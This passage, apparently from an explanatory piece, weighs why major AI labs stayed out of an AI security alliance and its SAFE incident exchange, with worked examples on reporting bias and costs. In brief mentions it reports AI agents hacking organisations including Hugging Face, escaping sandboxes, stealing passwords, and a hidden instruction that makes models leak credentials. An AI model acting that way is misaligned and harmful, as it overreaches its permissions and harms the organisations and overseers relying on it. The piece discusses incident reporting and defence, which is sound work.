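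None of these motives makes an argument wrong. The Tom's Hardware reader who priced the hardware also called the Alliance a group of companies in fourth to twentieth place, desperate to stay relevant. Even if that were true, a buyer couldn't infer from it whether OpenShell blocks an unauthorised connection.

A company's motives matter more when people have to take its word for something. Suppose a vendor would praise its sandbox 95 percent of the time if it worked well and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. A buyer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the sandbox worked well should raise that to only about 51 percent after hearing the praise, because the vendor would probably have given it anyway. If an independent tester tries to break out of the sandbox and publishes the method, the buyer can check the result and doesn't need to care who paid for the test.

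People also learn more from a company when it argues against its own interest. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are better evidence that the July letter has some merit than NVIDIA's, because both companies still depend on closed models, as Axios noted. The signatures aren't proof, since signing required little of them and refusing would have brought bad publicity, as it did for Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are outside

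None of the four labs is known to have publicly explained its absence from the Alliance. Muncaster wrote the day after the launch that it wasn't clear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent.

The Stack reported in September that NVIDIA had "failed to convince" OpenAI and Anthropic to join the Alliance, and that Amodei had attributed Anthropic's decision to his concerns about the weaponisation of open-weight models. But in his statement of 27 July, Amodei explained why he disagreed with parts of the open-weights letter and never mentioned the Alliance. NVIDIA launched the Alliance the same day, so his response to the letter is easy to confuse with Anthropic's decision not to join. He may have the same objection to the letter and the Alliance, but that is an inference.

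Other explanations are also inferences, and each fits some of the labs better than others:

- **Fear of reporting incidents.** OpenAI and Anthropic both had embarrassing incidents in July, and SAFE would make such reports a duty. However, the Alliance published the draft eight days after its launch, so the draft can't explain why the labs weren't there on the first day. It could explain why they have stayed away since.
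- **Enough groups already.** All four labs can share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and most of them also support Akrites and CoSAI. But Microsoft and Amazon have the same options and joined anyway.
- **Reluctance to follow NVIDIA.** Google designs its own AI chips and may not have wanted to support a competitor's project. Amazon designs chips too, though, and it joined while NVIDIA was still in charge. The move to the Linux Foundation should have weakened this objection, yet Google was still missing in late October.
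- **Opposition to the campaign for open models.** This is plausible for Anthropic. It fits Google, OpenAI and Meta poorly because they signed the letter, and Meta also spent years publishing the weights of its Llama models.
- **Waiting for one another.** In the worked example, identical labs stay out because none wants to go first. This could apply to all four, but it is also the hardest explanation to test from outside.

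Later events could help show why labs stayed out. If they join soon after the Alliance publishes a charter, doubts about who controls it probably mattered. If they wait until Congress passes a safe harbour, liability was more likely the obstacle. A lab could also publish its reasons.

### What others lose when the big labs stay out

The incidents that made SAFE seem urgent involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company belongs to the Alliance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Hugging Face was one of several organisations that OpenAI's models hacked. Hugging Face could give SAFE its own account of the intrusion, but it couldn't explain what the agents had been doing beforehand or why OpenAI's staff had dismissed the earlier alert. OpenAI published a technical report on this incident, but SAFE is supposed to collect information about incidents that companies wouldn't otherwise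 publish.

If the closed labs stayed out, SAFE would still receive some reports about their models. The draft covers both open and proprietary systems, so a bank in the exchange would report it if its Claude-based agent stole a password. The bank could supply the prompts, tool calls and permissions, but only Anthropic could say whether a change in training had made the behaviour more likely or whether other customers had seen it. SAFE would receive no reports of incidents during the labs' private tests, which may give the earliest warning of what the next public models can do.

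Missing reports could also distort the statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 incidents in a year, 60 with closed models and 40 with open ones. If SAFE receives reports of 30 percent of the closed-model incidents and 75 percent of the open-model ones, it will record 18 closed and 30 open. Open models would appear to account for most incidents when they accounted for 40 percent. The Alliance has reason to worry about this, because its members would be giving a regulator evidence against open models simply by reporting more carefully than the closed labs.

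The rules might be weaker too. A sandbox that holds a less capable agent may fail against a stronger one that finds a new flaw. Outsiders can test their rules on the labs' public products, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they ran NOOA with GPT-5.5. They normally can't test them on unreleased models or versions with reduced safeguards, both of which were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Kirkwood told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He has a strong case when it comes to rules on confining agents, because those labs have seen the most difficult escapes.

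Separate systems also duplicate work. Suppose one hidden instruction makes several models leak passwords. If SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum don't exchange findings, analysts in both could spend weeks investigating the same problem. Worse, SAFE might publish a filter for the instruction without knowing that a lab had already found three other wordings the filter wouldn't catch.

A single body that included every lab would fix much of this but create other dangers. A thief who stole its confidential reports would learn how agents had escaped at dozens of companies and which companies had not yet fixed the weakness. The Alliance warns that relying on a few closed AI providers creates single points of failure, as Tom's Hardware reported, and the same reasoning applies to relying on one incident exchange.

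One dominant body would also strongly influence what counts as an incident. Accascina expects a system created mainly by organisations close to the leading AI markets to reflect their concerns and vocabulary, even if nobody intends it to. A hospital might care most about an agent that gives a nurse the wrong patient's records, while a cloud provider might think mostly about stolen credentials. If the provider's categories were the only ones, the hospital's problem might not be counted. With two or three exchanges, researchers can compare what each one misses.

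The groups could stay independent and still agree on a common report format, remove company names and share the lessons. That would reduce duplicate work without putting all the raw logs in one place. The Forum could still limit the most dangerous details to a few people.

SAFE could also accept reports from labs that don't join the Alliance and give them the confidential findings in return. In the worked example, a lab that did this would avoid the dues, the meetings and any association with the lobbying. Reporting would still cost it $400,000 for findings worth $300,000, so it would be better off contributing code without reporting incidents. If a safe harbour cut the reporting cost to $100,000, the lab would gain $200,000 a year by reporting without joining.
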